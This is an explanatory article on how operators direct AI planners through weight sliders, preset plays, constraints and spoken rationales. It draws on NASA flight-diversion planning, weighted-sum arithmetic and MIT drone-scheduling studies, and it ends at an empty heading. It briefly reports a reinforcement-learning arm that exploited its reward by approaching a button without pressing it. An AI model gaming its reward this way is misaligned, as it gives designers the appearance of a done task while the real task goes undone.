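# Sliders and stated reasons as ways for operators to direct AI teammates

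## What it means to task an AI teammate

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of work that people and AI systems do together. One problem in the field is how the person in charge can direct a system that makes its own plans. That person can change how much weight the system's algorithm gives each factor, often by moving a slider, or can tell the system in words what to do and why. Researchers studying aircraft and military drones were working on both methods before the current generation of AI, and a NASA flight planner is a useful first example.

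*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a simulated ground station where one dispatcher follows up to 30 airliners over the western United States. In one scenario, a passenger falls critically ill and the dispatcher picks "Medical Emergency" from a menu. This choice tells a program named the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner to weight medical facilities and arrival time above everything else when it ranks the airports where the aircraft could land. The planner ranks Cheyenne first, although Denver is closer. The screen shows why: Cheyenne has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the runway, and Denver's is farther from the airport.

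Now suppose (this part is invented) that the crew radios to say the passenger has stopped breathing. She needs an ambulance crew on the tarmac, so flight time matters more than the length of the drive afterwards. The dispatcher can raise the importance of arrival time, lower that of medical facilities and run the planner again, which may well put Denver first. Conversely, a dispatcher who finds the nearest airport at the top of the list can raise the importance of medical care. With a human colleague, the dispatcher would only need to say, "Take the soonest airport, because she needs an ambulance crew and not a surgeon." NASA's planner could not process that sentence, because its voice commands were for tasks such as selecting an aircraft and starting the planner.

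### The terms

The dispatcher is the *operator*, the person who directs and supervises the AI system while it works (not the engineers who built it). A *tasking channel* is any means an operator uses to tell an AI system what to do or how to do it differently. The menu, the on-screen controls and the spoken sentence are all tasking channels.

NASA's planner rates each airport on the risks of the route, the approach and the landing, and on fuel, weather, terrain, distance and facilities, then combines the ratings into one overall score. The formula that combines them is the *objective function*, which a planner uses to score possible plans and choose the best. A *weight* is the number that sets how much one factor counts in that formula. (In work on neural networks, "weights" are the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Below, the word has that meaning only where noted.) A *slider*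 is an on-screen control that sets a weight or some other quantity.

A *rationale* is a reason, given in words, for an instruction, a judgement or a correction. In the dispatcher's sentence, "take the soonest airport" is the instruction and the rest is the rationale. The two can conflict if, for example, the soonest airport turns out to be an unstaffed strip with no ambulance within forty miles. Choosing that airport would follow the instruction but go against the rationale.

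*Directability* is how far one member of a team can influence what another does. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use the term to cover commands, role assignments, suggestions, and even warnings given because they will probably change what the other party does. They explain how the need for directability arises with the example of a blind person who takes on a guide dog to find the way, and then also needs to control where the dog goes. Similarly, someone who delegates work to an AI system then needs a way to direct it.

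*Inspectability* is how far someone can examine the workings behind a decision. It requires more than what Johnson and colleagues call observability, which is making one's status and knowledge of the task visible to others. A robot can display its position, battery level and next waypoint without its operator knowing why it turned left. The term applies to people too. It isn't obvious, for example, that the dispatcher can examine what produced the feeling that Cheyenne is wrong.

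The remaining term, *AI teammate*, is the contested one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee report focused mainly on military operations, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the whole metaphor. He argues that designers can't deliver a perfect teammate, so the word will mislead users, and that names such as "supertool" or "active appliance" make it clearer that the human is in control. The committee replies that team membership depends on function, so a search dog can be a teammate but a soldier's helmet can't, because it has no interdependent part in the work. Calling a system a teammate also doesn't give it equal authority, since the committee, like most of the field, wants the human in charge.

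The committee says a teammate should have some autonomy in carrying out its part, so NASA's planner, which only recommends, is a marginal case. The label matters little for tasking, because the dispatcher wants the planner to reconsider putting Cheyenne first, whatever the planner is called. Shneiderman's worry does apply in one respect. Operators may assume that a system that accepts ordinary sentences has understood them as a colleague would, which nobody assumes about a slider.

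### Where the idea comes from

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, recounts that NASA's work on teaming began with the question of whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two, helped by automation and someone on the ground. As the researchers added automation, the pilots and dispatchers who tried it began to distrust it because they could not see the reasons for its suggestions. One participant complained, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time," and relied on personal judgement instead. That version of the planner already let operators adjust the weight given to each factor. This one comment suggests that being able to direct the tool was of little use without being able to inspect its reasoning.

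The researchers' remedy was to borrow from crew resource management, the model of good teamwork that aviation has developed over some forty years for human crews. They drew three tenets from it:

- **Two-way communication.** Operator and automation exchange mission goals and rationale, in a language that both share.
- **Transparency.** The automation shows what it is doing and why, in terms that fit how the operator already thinks about the job.
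- **An interface the operator directs.** The division of tasks between person and machine shifts with the situation, at the operator's direction. Battiste and colleagues put this more strictly: the operator may delegate tasks, but only the human executes the final action.

Under the first tenet, goals and reasons should pass in both directions, and Battiste and colleagues want goals discussed explicitly so that the machine doesn't have to infer what the person intends. NASA's system was lopsided, because the planner gave the operator short statements of reasoning and a table of factors in meaningful units (nautical miles rather than a bare score), while the operator gave the planner only slider positions. Both NASA papers describe the operator as "negotiating" with the system, but that overstates the exchange, since the planner only recalculates and cannot offer counter-arguments. Operators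 liked the arrangement, and pilots in a later trial asked for a voice interface that used natural language.

Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, expands the list of tenets to five principles by adding shared situation awareness and meaningful human control. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that meaningful human control requires the human to have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A slider lets the human affect the system's behaviour and perhaps helps them predict it. It does not give them more time, and the dispatcher with a dying passenger and 29 other flights may have very little.

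### How much the operator has to spell out

Tasking channels differ in how specific the operator's input must be. The National Academies call this *granularity of control* and distinguish four levels. Under manual control, the dispatcher would work out the diversion airport and route alone. Under programmable control, the dispatcher sets each parameter of the task and the machine does the rest. At the third level, the operator calls up a *play*, a preset but adaptable pattern of behaviour known to work for some purpose, much as a coach calls a play from a playbook. "Medical Emergency" is one of 13 plays at NASA's ground station; it starts the planner with preset weights and brings up a checklist that divides the tasks between human and machine. Under goal-based control, the fourth level, the operator supplies only the goal, such as getting this passenger to care in time.

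The coarse end of this scale is attractive because it reduces the operator's workload. With programmable control, the operator has to set up the automation again for each set of conditions. The committee cites experiments in which plays reduced this work, even in conditions the plays weren't designed for. But operators who specify less may also follow the automation less closely, and so be less likely to notice when something unusual requires them to intervene. The committee considers this a likely risk that needs research, and doesn't claim to know how large it is.

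Sliders belong at the programmable level, since a weight is a parameter. But NASA's design puts them inside a play, so the dispatcher starts with a sensible set of weights and changes them only when the preset doesn't fit. This is close to Miller's requirement, in *Delegation Architectures*, that any good delegation scheme let the supervisor give loose guidance or detailed instructions as the case requires. In his prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, an operator could get a workable mission plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or go on to specify individual manoeuvres.

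Miller also sorts delegation into five kinds by what the operator supplies, which shows more exactly what a slider is. The third column of the table below applies each kind to the sick passenger example.

| The operator supplies | The system must | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | "Get her to care within the hour" |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | "Fly this route to Denver" |
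| Things to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it cannot | "Stay out of the storm cells" |
| Things to include | Achieve or perform them, or report that it cannot | "Land where an ambulance is waiting" |
| A policy, meaning how much various outcomes are worth | Get the most value the policy allows | "Count arrival time above hospital distance" |

A set of weights is a policy in this sense. Miller recommends policies for supervisors who have no single end state in mind, or who must give their orders long before they know the circumstances. He applied them to a commander's guidance on who gets bandwidth on a battlefield network. The gap in the last row of the middle column matters for any use of sliders. A system has to report when it can't comply with a goal, a plan or a constraint, but with a policy it has no such failure to report, because any set of weights, however badly chosen, ranks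 some option first.

Miller's table doesn't include rationales, and they have no fixed place on the granularity scale. An instruction in words can be as specific as a heading and an altitude, or as broad as "save her". A reason given alone ("she can't wait") is at the coarse end of the scale or beyond it, because the system must work out for itself what to do. People can talk to each other like this only because they already share so much knowledge. Trained pilots who hear "airfield denial", one of the plays in Miller's prototype, know that the mission has an approach, an attack and a departure. Miller had to build the same knowledge into his software before it could act on the phrase. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, the later paper by Miller and Parasuraman, states the general point that delegation requires a task model that supervisor and subordinate share.

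Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, accept instructions in ordinary sentences without a hand-built model of each task, so words have become the usual way to task an AI system. Such a system may still share only the operator's vocabulary, not their understanding of the task.

### Four points at which an input can fail

Between the dispatcher's priorities and the aircraft's new destination an input can go wrong in four places.

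Tasking can go wrong before the dispatcher enters anything, because *the operator does not know the priority or cannot state it*. To set a slider, the dispatcher has to choose a quantity, but they may be sure that minutes matter more than miles for this passenger and not know whether they matter twice as much or ten times as much. Giving a rationale doesn't require a number, but the dispatcher does have to know what prompted their objection to Cheyenne, and psychologists have long disputed how well people know such things about themselves.

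An operator with a clear priority may still have *a control that cannot express it*. Suppose the passenger has severe burns and the dispatcher wants a hospital with a burns unit. If the medical factor measures only the distance to a trauma centre, no slider position can convey this. Turning it up makes the planner favour nearby trauma centres more strongly, whether or not they have burns units. The dispatcher could ask for a burns unit, or anything else, in a sentence. Amounts are hard to specify in words, however, and "give time a bit more importance" could mean almost any change of weight.

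*The system may also fail to act on the input*. With an explicit formula, this is easy to check in principle. The new weight enters the calculation, so if Cheyenne stays on top, it still has the best score. That might be a failure, if the dispatcher meant the change to be decisive, or it might be the right answer under the new priorities. A system that takes instructions in words can fail in more ways. It may accept the instruction and plan exactly as before, or it may follow the instruction but ignore the reason, and send the aircraft to the strip without an ambulance.

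Finally, *the operator may be unable to tell what the system did*. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They also wondered why it had made certain decisions. The dispatcher is better off because the factors and weights are displayed, but still has to interpret an unchanged list. If Cheyenne is at the top for a second time, the change of weight could have been too small, the planner may have no factor for what the dispatcher cares about, or the new setting may never have reached the calculation. In the first case the dispatcher should move the slider further, but in the other two even its maximum setting will leave Cheyenne at the top.

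## How a slider changes what a planner chooses

How far the dispatcher must move a slider to dislodge Cheyenne depends on a short calculation that most planners with adjustable weights share. The software scores each option on each factor, converts the scores to a common scale, multiplies each score by the weight of its factor and adds up the results. The option with the highest total wins:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

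Here V is the option's total, v₁ is its score on the first factor, w₁ is the weight of that factor, and n is the number of factors. The weights usually add up to 1, so a dispatcher who raises one lowers the share of the rest. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) teaches British civil servants this formula for decisions such as where to route a road. Robotics researchers call it a *weighted sum* and usually apply it to costs instead of scores, so the lowest total wins. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to combine a robot's objectives.

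Designers also use weighted sums to train learning systems. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained simulated human arms to press buttons and follow targets. Their reward function was a bonus for completing the task minus penalties for distance from the target and for effort, each with its own weight. When such terms are combined carelessly, the system can exploit loopholes. In one typical failure, the arm moved towards the button but never pressed it. With the most advanced models, each change to the reward required another 12 to 72 hours of training, whereas a flight planner only has to redo a sum.

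Because the formula adds the factors' weighted scores, a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another. The weights set how much of one factor offsets a given amount of another, so they have meaning only relative to the scales used to score the factors.

### Three airports

Suppose a dispatcher is choosing among three airports and cares about two factors, flight time and the distance from the runway to a hospital. (All the figures are invented, and NASA's planner is more elaborate.) The planner scores the airports on each factor, giving the best a 1, the worst a 0, and the others proportional scores in between. One slider sets w, the weight of flight time, and hospital distance gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

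| Airport | Flight time | Distance to hospital | Time score | Hospital score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 20 km | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 30 min | 2 km | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 21 min | 11 km | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.05w |

The planner chooses B when w is below 0.5 and A when it is above. It never chooses C, the compromise, because C's total is at most 0.5 and the higher of A's and B's totals is always at least 0.5. When that higher total is exactly 0.5, C's is only 0.475.

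The planner's choice changes at only one point on the slider and stays the same over a long range on either side. A dispatcher who drags the slider from 0.9 to 0.55 cuts the weight of time by more than a third and still gets A. Dragging it slightly further, to 0.45, sends the aircraft to an airport 20 minutes farther away. The totals change as the slider moves, so a planner that displays them at least shows the dispatcher that the input arrived.

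A planner with more options has more slider positions where its choice can change, but perhaps fewer than an operator would expect. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) tried 200 random settings of the weights on each of four simulated problems and counted the clearly different paths. They found nine for a robot passing two obstacles, 22 for a self-driving car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, and 11 and 6 for two versions of a route-finding problem. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) also warns that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced solutions, so moving a slider one centimetre may change nothing while the next centimetre changes a great deal.

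### An airport nobody would choose

Now add airport D, which is 50 minutes away and 20 km from a hospital. A is no farther from a hospital and 40 minutes nearer, so no dispatcher would pick D, and the planner doesn't pick it either. But D is now the slowest flight on the list. The time scale has to stretch to 50 minutes, and B's half-hour flight, which used to score 0, scores 0.5. With the slider untouched at w = 0.6, the totals are:

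| Airport | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.635 |
| D | – | 0 |

The choice has changed from A to B, and A has dropped from first place to third.

The rate of exchange between minutes and kilometres explains why. On the original list, a weight of 0.6 covered a range of 20 minutes and a weight of 0.4 covered a range of 18 km, so a minute was worth 0.03 and a kilometre about 0.022. A minute was therefore worth 1.35 km. D doubles the range of flight times, which halves the value of a minute to about 0.68 km. Choosing A over B means accepting 18 more kilometres by road to save 20 minutes in the air, which makes sense only if a minute is worth more than 0.9 km. To restore the old rate, the dispatcher would have to move the slider to 0.75, but the screen would not show this.

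Decision analysts have argued over a similar effect in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that derives scores and weights from pairwise comparisons. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, an older British government manual, adding an option can reverse the order of two others, which many analysts think is inconsistent with rational evaluation. The manual also says the ranking should be the same whether analysts scale scores to the options on the list or to limits set in advance. That is true if someone works out new weights for each scale, but a slider left at 0.6 from the previous emergency doesn't meet this condition. Neither do a play's preset weights if its planner rescales the factors for every new list.

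### Compromises out of reach

Many people would choose C, which is 9 km closer to a hospital than A but takes 11 more minutes to reach. It loses because it is slightly worse than an airport exactly midway between A and B on both measures, which would be 20 minutes away and 11 km from a hospital. C is also 11 km from a hospital but takes one minute longer to reach.

A chart makes the reason easier to see. Each airport is a point, with flight time along the bottom and hospital distance up the side, so the best corner is the bottom left. Points with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. If that line moves out from the best corner without changing slope, the first airport it touches has the highest total. Seen from that corner, C lies just beyond the line joining A and B, so the moving line reaches A or B first whatever the weights.

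Researchers call an option *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no other option is at least as good on every factor and better on one. C is efficient and D is not. A weighted sum always chooses an efficient option as long as no weight is zero, but there are some efficient options it never chooses, whatever the weights. Kalavadia and colleagues explain that it can find only those on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would take if it were stretched around all the points. Their example is an indoor robot that must balance a short path against keeping clear of obstacles. One good path runs between two obstacles, but no weights will produce it. Wilde and colleagues attribute this to the obstacles, because a route that passes on the left cannot shift gradually into one that passes on the right.

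How often this happens in practice is less clear. In earlier work, Mitchell and Sastry admitted that the method could miss a usable path but reported no trouble in their own experiments. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* disputes their reassurance and shows such gaps in a published test problem.

There are two ways to let C win. The first is to change the scale. The planner above treats every minute alike, so C's 21 minutes score 0.45. If medical advisers judged that delay does little harm until about 20 minutes but a lot after that, the designers could score 21 minutes at 0.7. C would then total 0.6 at w = 0.5 and win. The Government Analysis Function recommends curves of this kind for careful work. In its example of an emergency call system, an improvement from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but an improvement from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. The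 operator's slider changes the weight but not the curve, so by drawing the curve the designers have partly decided which compromises the operator can reach.

The second way is to change the formula. A *weighted maximum* measures how far each option falls short of the best on each factor, multiplies each shortfall by that factor's weight, and takes the largest result as the option's score. The option with the lowest score wins. At w = 0.5, A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.275, and C wins at every setting from about 0.33 to 0.65. This formula can reach every efficient option. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, the same 200 random settings gave 17, 29, 40 and 10 different paths with the weighted maximum, compared with 9, 22, 11 and 6 with the weighted sum.

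A weighted maximum ignores everything about an option except its worst point, so a weight no longer works as a rate of exchange. Picking from a list of airports is easy either way, but constructing a route on a map is much harder with a weighted maximum, because no known method stays fast on every map as the map grows. Kalavadia and colleagues offer an approximate search that runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones. They also prove that, with n factors, a planner that keeps to the weighted sum makes a choice at most n times as bad as the best available, as measured by the weighted maximum. At w = 0.5 the three airports come close to that limit, since A and B are each 1.8 times as bad as C.

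### Factors that overlap, go missing or depend on each other

Suppose the planner also has a slider for distance flown, and that distance rises in step with flight time. The dispatcher sets time at 0.4, hospital at 0.4 and distance at 0.2. Time and hospital, the two things the dispatcher cares about, have equal weight, yet A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 because A's shorter flight is double counted, once as time and once as distance. NASA's planner rates both weather and the risk of the approach, and both distance and fuel. These pairs could easily overlap unless its designers separated them.

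*Multi-criteria analysis* has a good test for double counting. If two airports differ only in the distance flown and the dispatcher doesn't care which one the aircraft goes to, distance adds nothing that time has not already covered, and the designers should drop it. If the dispatcher does care, they should be able to give a reason, such as the cost of fuel, and the formula should use that factor instead. Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. In the manual's example, a drug company values both the medical need for a drug and its commercial return. The two usually rise together, but the company may still care about each for its own sake.

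A factor with no slider, such as the burns unit, effectively has a weight of zero. Moving another slider may by chance bring an airport with a burns unit to the top, and the dispatcher could then wrongly believe that the planner had taken the burns unit into account.

The formula also assumes that the rate of exchange between two factors doesn't depend on a third. If a helicopter is waiting at A, 20 km to the hospital matters far less than it would by road, and no single weight on hospital distance is right for all three airports. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for "it depends" when they ask people for weights, because people usually reveal the problem this way. Sometimes the designers can merge the factors into one, such as the time until the passenger reaches a hospital. If an ambulance averages 60 km/h, that time is 30 minutes by way of A and 32 by way of B or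 C, and the dispatcher no longer needs a slider. This doesn't work for the passenger who has stopped breathing, because she needs the ambulance crew before the hospital.

### Ruling an option out

Some instructions are meant to rule out an option, however well it scores on other factors. Suppose there is a thunderstorm over A's runway, and the planner has a weather factor on which A scores 0 and the other two score 1. The weights are 0.6 for time, 0.2 for the hospital and 0.2 for weather. Because the flight to A is so short, A still has the highest total, with 0.6 against 0.57 for C and 0.4 for B, and the planner recommends landing in the storm.

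The dispatcher can raise the weight of weather. A weight above 0.5 would decide the choice on this list, since the other factors together could not outweigh the storm. But weather varies in severity, and with a weight that large the planner would also pass over a good airport under light cloud for a distant one under clear sky. If there are storms over every airport, the least stormy still scores 1, because the scale runs from the worst weather on the list to the best.

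Lowering a weight is even less useful for prohibiting a choice. Suppose the dispatcher wants to keep the aircraft away from military airfields, which score well on runway length. Lowering the weight of runway length removes a reason to choose them but adds no reason to avoid them, so the planner will still choose a military airfield if it is close enough. At a weight of zero, the planner only ignores the factor, although one planner built at MIT did set a weight to zero as a safeguard.

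A prohibition needs a *constraint*, a condition that an option must meet before the planner adds up any totals. The planner removes every airport with a storm overhead and applies the weights to the rest. *Multi-criteria analysis* calls such a minimum a hurdle, and an option that fails it cannot make up for the failure with strengths elsewhere. A constraint can also fail visibly, as Miller's scheme requires. If every airport has a storm overhead, none passes, and the planner has to tell the dispatcher. But a constraint can be too strict. A rule against any airport with a storm within 50 km might remove the only one the passenger could reach in time, and the Government Analysis Function cautions analysts against restricting the range unnecessarily.

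### Limits in place of weights

An operator can use limits for ordinary trade-offs too. "Get there as fast as possible, but no more than 12 km from a hospital" selects C, since A is too far from a hospital and B is slower. Kalavadia and colleagues list this method, optimising one factor and capping the others, among the standard ways to reach options that a weighted sum misses. The cap stays in kilometres, so adding D doesn't change the choice. But the cap also rules out an airport 12.1 km from a hospital, however fast the flight.

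Lin and Goodrich (2015), in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, tested controls that set limits on a drone's path. Their software plans a search for a missing person. It uses a map of where the person is likely to be and looks for the path that covers the most probability in a fixed flight time. The operator can drag a marker to where one stretch of the flight must end and use a slider to set how many minutes that stretch may take. The suggested path changes on the screen as the slider moves. A setting of twenty minutes puts the same limit on that stretch in every search, whatever other paths are available.

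In the experiment, 26 students planned searches for an easier and a harder scenario. They planned with the sliders, by flying the drone by hand with the arrow keys, and by joining ready-made patterns such as spirals. As a percentage of the best score anyone achieved in the scenario, they averaged 94.6 with the sliders, 72.75 with the patterns and 59.4 by hand. The sliders took no more mental effort than the patterns. The planner working alone scored 96.13 in the easier scenario and 78.33 in the harder one, and about nine in ten students beat it with the sliders.

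The students may have worked harder than they needed to. Given only a single endpoint, the planner scored 99.47 and 98.58 in the best of three tries, which few students matched. In the harder scenario, a slower algorithm with no human input also beat the students' average. Lin and Goodrich had no group with weight sliders, so their experiment supports giving the planner a little human guidance but doesn't show whether limits work better than weights.

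The study does show that a plan can satisfy a limit without serving its purpose. Many students felt that the planner wasn't doing what they wanted. A student might put the marker in a promising area, and the planner would draw a path that spent most of the flight somewhere else and reached the marker at the very end. That path satisfied the constraint and scored higher. Lin and Goodrich suggest using the marker to give an area priority, for instance after a ground team has found a piece of clothing there, but the marker only fixes where the stretch ends. Students could only force the drone into the area by using the time slider, and planning turned into what the researchers call a fight. Most students thought the sliding controls gave the best results, yet 69 per cent preferred the patterns. Lin and Goodrich blame this partly on the lack of an undo button.

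### What better design can repair

Decision analysts have known about most of these problems for decades. Someone who likes sliders could fairly object that the airport example only shows a badly made one, and much of what is wrong with it can be fixed.

The simplest repair is a fixed scale. If the designers score flight time from 0 to 60 minutes and hospital distance from 0 to 30 km, whatever is on the list, the choice between A and B flips at about w = 0.64 with or without D. Dropping inefficient options before scaling is a weaker repair. It would remove D, but an airport 50 minutes away and 1 km from a hospital would stay on the list because it is efficient, and it would stretch the time scale just as far. Even with a fixed scale, the designers need to choose weights that suit it, since at w = 0.6 the planner now selects B instead of A.

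In *swing weighting*, analysts ask how much the difference between the best and worst times matters compared with the difference between the best and worst hospital distances, rather than how important time is in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's guide to appraising spending, explains this with a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly distinguishes them. The dispatcher might give 100 points to the swing from 30 minutes to 10 and 67 to the swing from 20 km to 2, which makes w = 0.6. Once D has doubled the swing in time, a dispatcher with the same priorities would give it 200 points, which makes w = 0.75.

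The supplement calls for a facilitator and at least half a day for all but the simplest of these exercises, but a dispatcher in an emergency may have two minutes. People also tend to adjust their weights too little when the range changes, so asking them again may not be enough. Software could do the conversion instead. A slider marked "one minute is worth 1.35 km" would keep its meaning when D appeared, and the planner could calculate the new weight.

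Designers can also even out the dead zones. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) presents a method for picking a set of weights whose solutions cover the range of trade-offs evenly. Those weights could serve as the stops on a slider, so that each click makes a comparable difference. A planner could also warn the operator when a small change in the weights would change its choice. In the Treasury supplement's worked example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one factor from 50 to 60 per cent, and taking five percentage points from each of two others, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5.

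The planner can show several efficient options and let the operator pick, so that the operator can choose a compromise even if no slider setting ranks it first. NASA's planner already lists several airports in rank order, and Brandt and colleagues let operators look at others too. At w = 0.6, C comes second on the original list, so a dispatcher who reads past the first line can choose it. The dispatcher can't choose C only when the system acts on its top result without showing the rest.

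Routes are harder to list than airports because the planner has to construct each one, and rerunning it for every setting of the weights takes time. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner that builds up the whole set of efficient routes in a single search. Kalavadia and colleagues object that such methods give the operator no way to ask for a particular trade-off. This doesn't matter when there are only three airports to choose from, but an operator whose drones replan every minute would have to read a new list of routes each time.

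## What happened when operators could change the weights

Operators who could change a planner's weights liked having the option and usually felt more confident in their decisions, but the few experiments that measured their performance found no reliable improvement. Liking a control, feeling confident with it, keeping track of the situation and doing the job well are separate outcomes, and a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in another. These outcomes diverged most clearly in an MIT experiment with drones that needed new plans every few minutes.

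### Five priorities for four vehicles

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 students and researchers each supervise three simulated aircraft, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed the hostile ones. A planning algorithm divided the tasks among the vehicles. The operator identified the targets, approved every missile launch, and accepted, rejected or altered the algorithm's schedules. Whenever the algorithm found a schedule at least 5 per cent better than the current one, a button flashed green and an alert sounded.

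Ten of the operators worked with a fixed objective function. The other twenty could tell the planner which of five things mattered: covering new ground, carrying out the searches they had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Of these twenty, ten used a row of buttons to select one priority at a time, and ten used checkboxes to select any combination.

Operators could only turn each priority on or off. A selected priority had a weight of 1, and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05. Clare and colleagues chose on/off weights over sliders because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people who estimate a number from a starting value tend to adjust it too little. Someone who finds a slider at 0.4 and wants it much higher might stop at 0.5. The one exception was the weight for destroying hostile targets, which fell to 0 when unselected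 so that the planner would never schedule an attack without the operator's permission.

Each operator ran two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

- Cover as much area as possible, and destroy nothing.
- Search two named quarters of the map, with tracking as the second priority, and still destroy nothing.
- Track every target closely, with fuel second and the destruction of hostile targets third.
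- Destroy all hostile targets.

Operators could not express the third set of orders with either control. The buttons allowed only one priority, and the checkboxes gave every ticked priority the same weight. Clare and colleagues suggest that later designs could let operators rank the priorities or mark each one high, medium or low.

### Equal results and greater confidence

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the targets they found, the time they spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The fixed objective function also used a different formula from the adjustable one. It rewarded the number of tasks assigned, with extra weight for urgent ones, and penalised time lost switching between them. The effects of changing the formula and of letting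 operators adjust the weights could therefore have cancelled each other out. Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators improved on what the system could have achieved alone. They also describe an earlier planning tool that let people rank the criteria for allocating resources. Its users needed fewer steps than people with a more manual tool but did no better.

Operators who could adjust the weights kept better track of the mission in some respects. When messages arrived with intelligence about unidentified targets, both groups with adjustable weights relabeled the targets as friendly or hostile more accurately than the fixed-formula group. The checkbox group answered questions about the state of the mission more accurately than the button group, but its lead over the fixed-formula group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). In the mission with changing orders, checkbox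 users also replied to two timed questions faster than people with the fixed formula, which suggests that they had attention to spare. Clare and colleagues think that choosing the goals kept operators more involved in the mission.

The checkbox group rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, but they didn't perform better overall and weren't significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A button user could not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. The controls showed these people what they had asked for, but not how the planner had turned the request into a schedule.

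Part of the trouble may be that people don't naturally think about a mission in terms of weights. According to Clare and colleagues, Hanson and others observed that people planning drone routes with an algorithm thought less about numerical optimisation than about overall goals and tactics. Ticking "track targets" is closer to stating a goal than setting a weight to 0.7, but the operator still has to translate a tactic into a list of priorities.

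### One priority at a time

The button group changed the planner's priorities an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for the checkbox group. Button users made at least one change in two-thirds of their planning sessions, compared with about one-third for checkbox users. Four of the ten button users complained in writing about being limited to a single priority. Someone who wants the vehicles to both track targets and save fuel has to select one priority, look at the plan, try the other, and settle for the better of the two plans.

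The buttons did have one advantage, which appeared in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders. Finding new targets was the overriding aim then, and the button group found more of them than either of the other groups. The buttons suited an order with one aim because a selected priority counted 20 times as much as an unselected one, so it almost decided the plan by itself.

Three operators, all using the buttons, broke their orders by destroying a hostile target during the first ten minutes of that mission, when attacks were forbidden. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching gave these operators more chances to make a mistake, although they also mention inexperience, too little training and poor design as possible causes. The pattern deserves attention, but it could be luck, since three such errors spread at random among 30 operators would all fall in the same group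 about one time in eleven.

Each error seems to have taken two steps. The operator had to select the attack priority before the planner would send the armed drone after a target, and then had to approve the launch. An operator who clicks through all five buttons to compare the plans will also select the forbidden one. The zero weight stopped the planner from scheduling an attack unasked, but an operator could switch the weight back on. A constraint could have kept attacks out of every plan until the orders changed, whichever priority the operator selected.

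### When fixed weights scored best

Clare and colleagues describe a smaller experiment that Forest and colleagues ran before the MIT one. Six people planned drone missions against targets whose values and risks they knew in advance. They used several interfaces, some of which let them change the weights of five factors: the total value of the targets, risk, the share of the available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to hit the most valuable set of targets in the least time.

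By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. But participants gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control. They found adjusting the weights more intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

The software was good at trading value against time, and perhaps the operators made its plans worse by moving it away from the best trade-off. If so, the high ratings are a warning, because the operators most trusted the plans they had made worse.

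Forest and colleagues concluded that the operators had probably been pursuing aims that the score left out. In discussions after the experiment, participants confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time. Someone given a control for risk can reasonably assume that risk counts, but the score included only two of the five factors.

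The second explanation has better evidence behind it, but it doesn't fully excuse the operators. A commander who wanted the targets hit quickly, whatever the losses, would say that the operators had substituted their own priorities for the orders, while one who had forgotten to mention losses would be glad that they had. Neither the score nor an explanation given afterwards can distinguish these cases. The experimenters would have had to ask the operators what they were aiming for before they changed the weights, and then score each plan against that aim as well as the official one. Six people are also too few to show how often either case occurs, and they had up to 15 minutes for each plan, far longer than an operator has during a mission.

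### NASA's dispatchers

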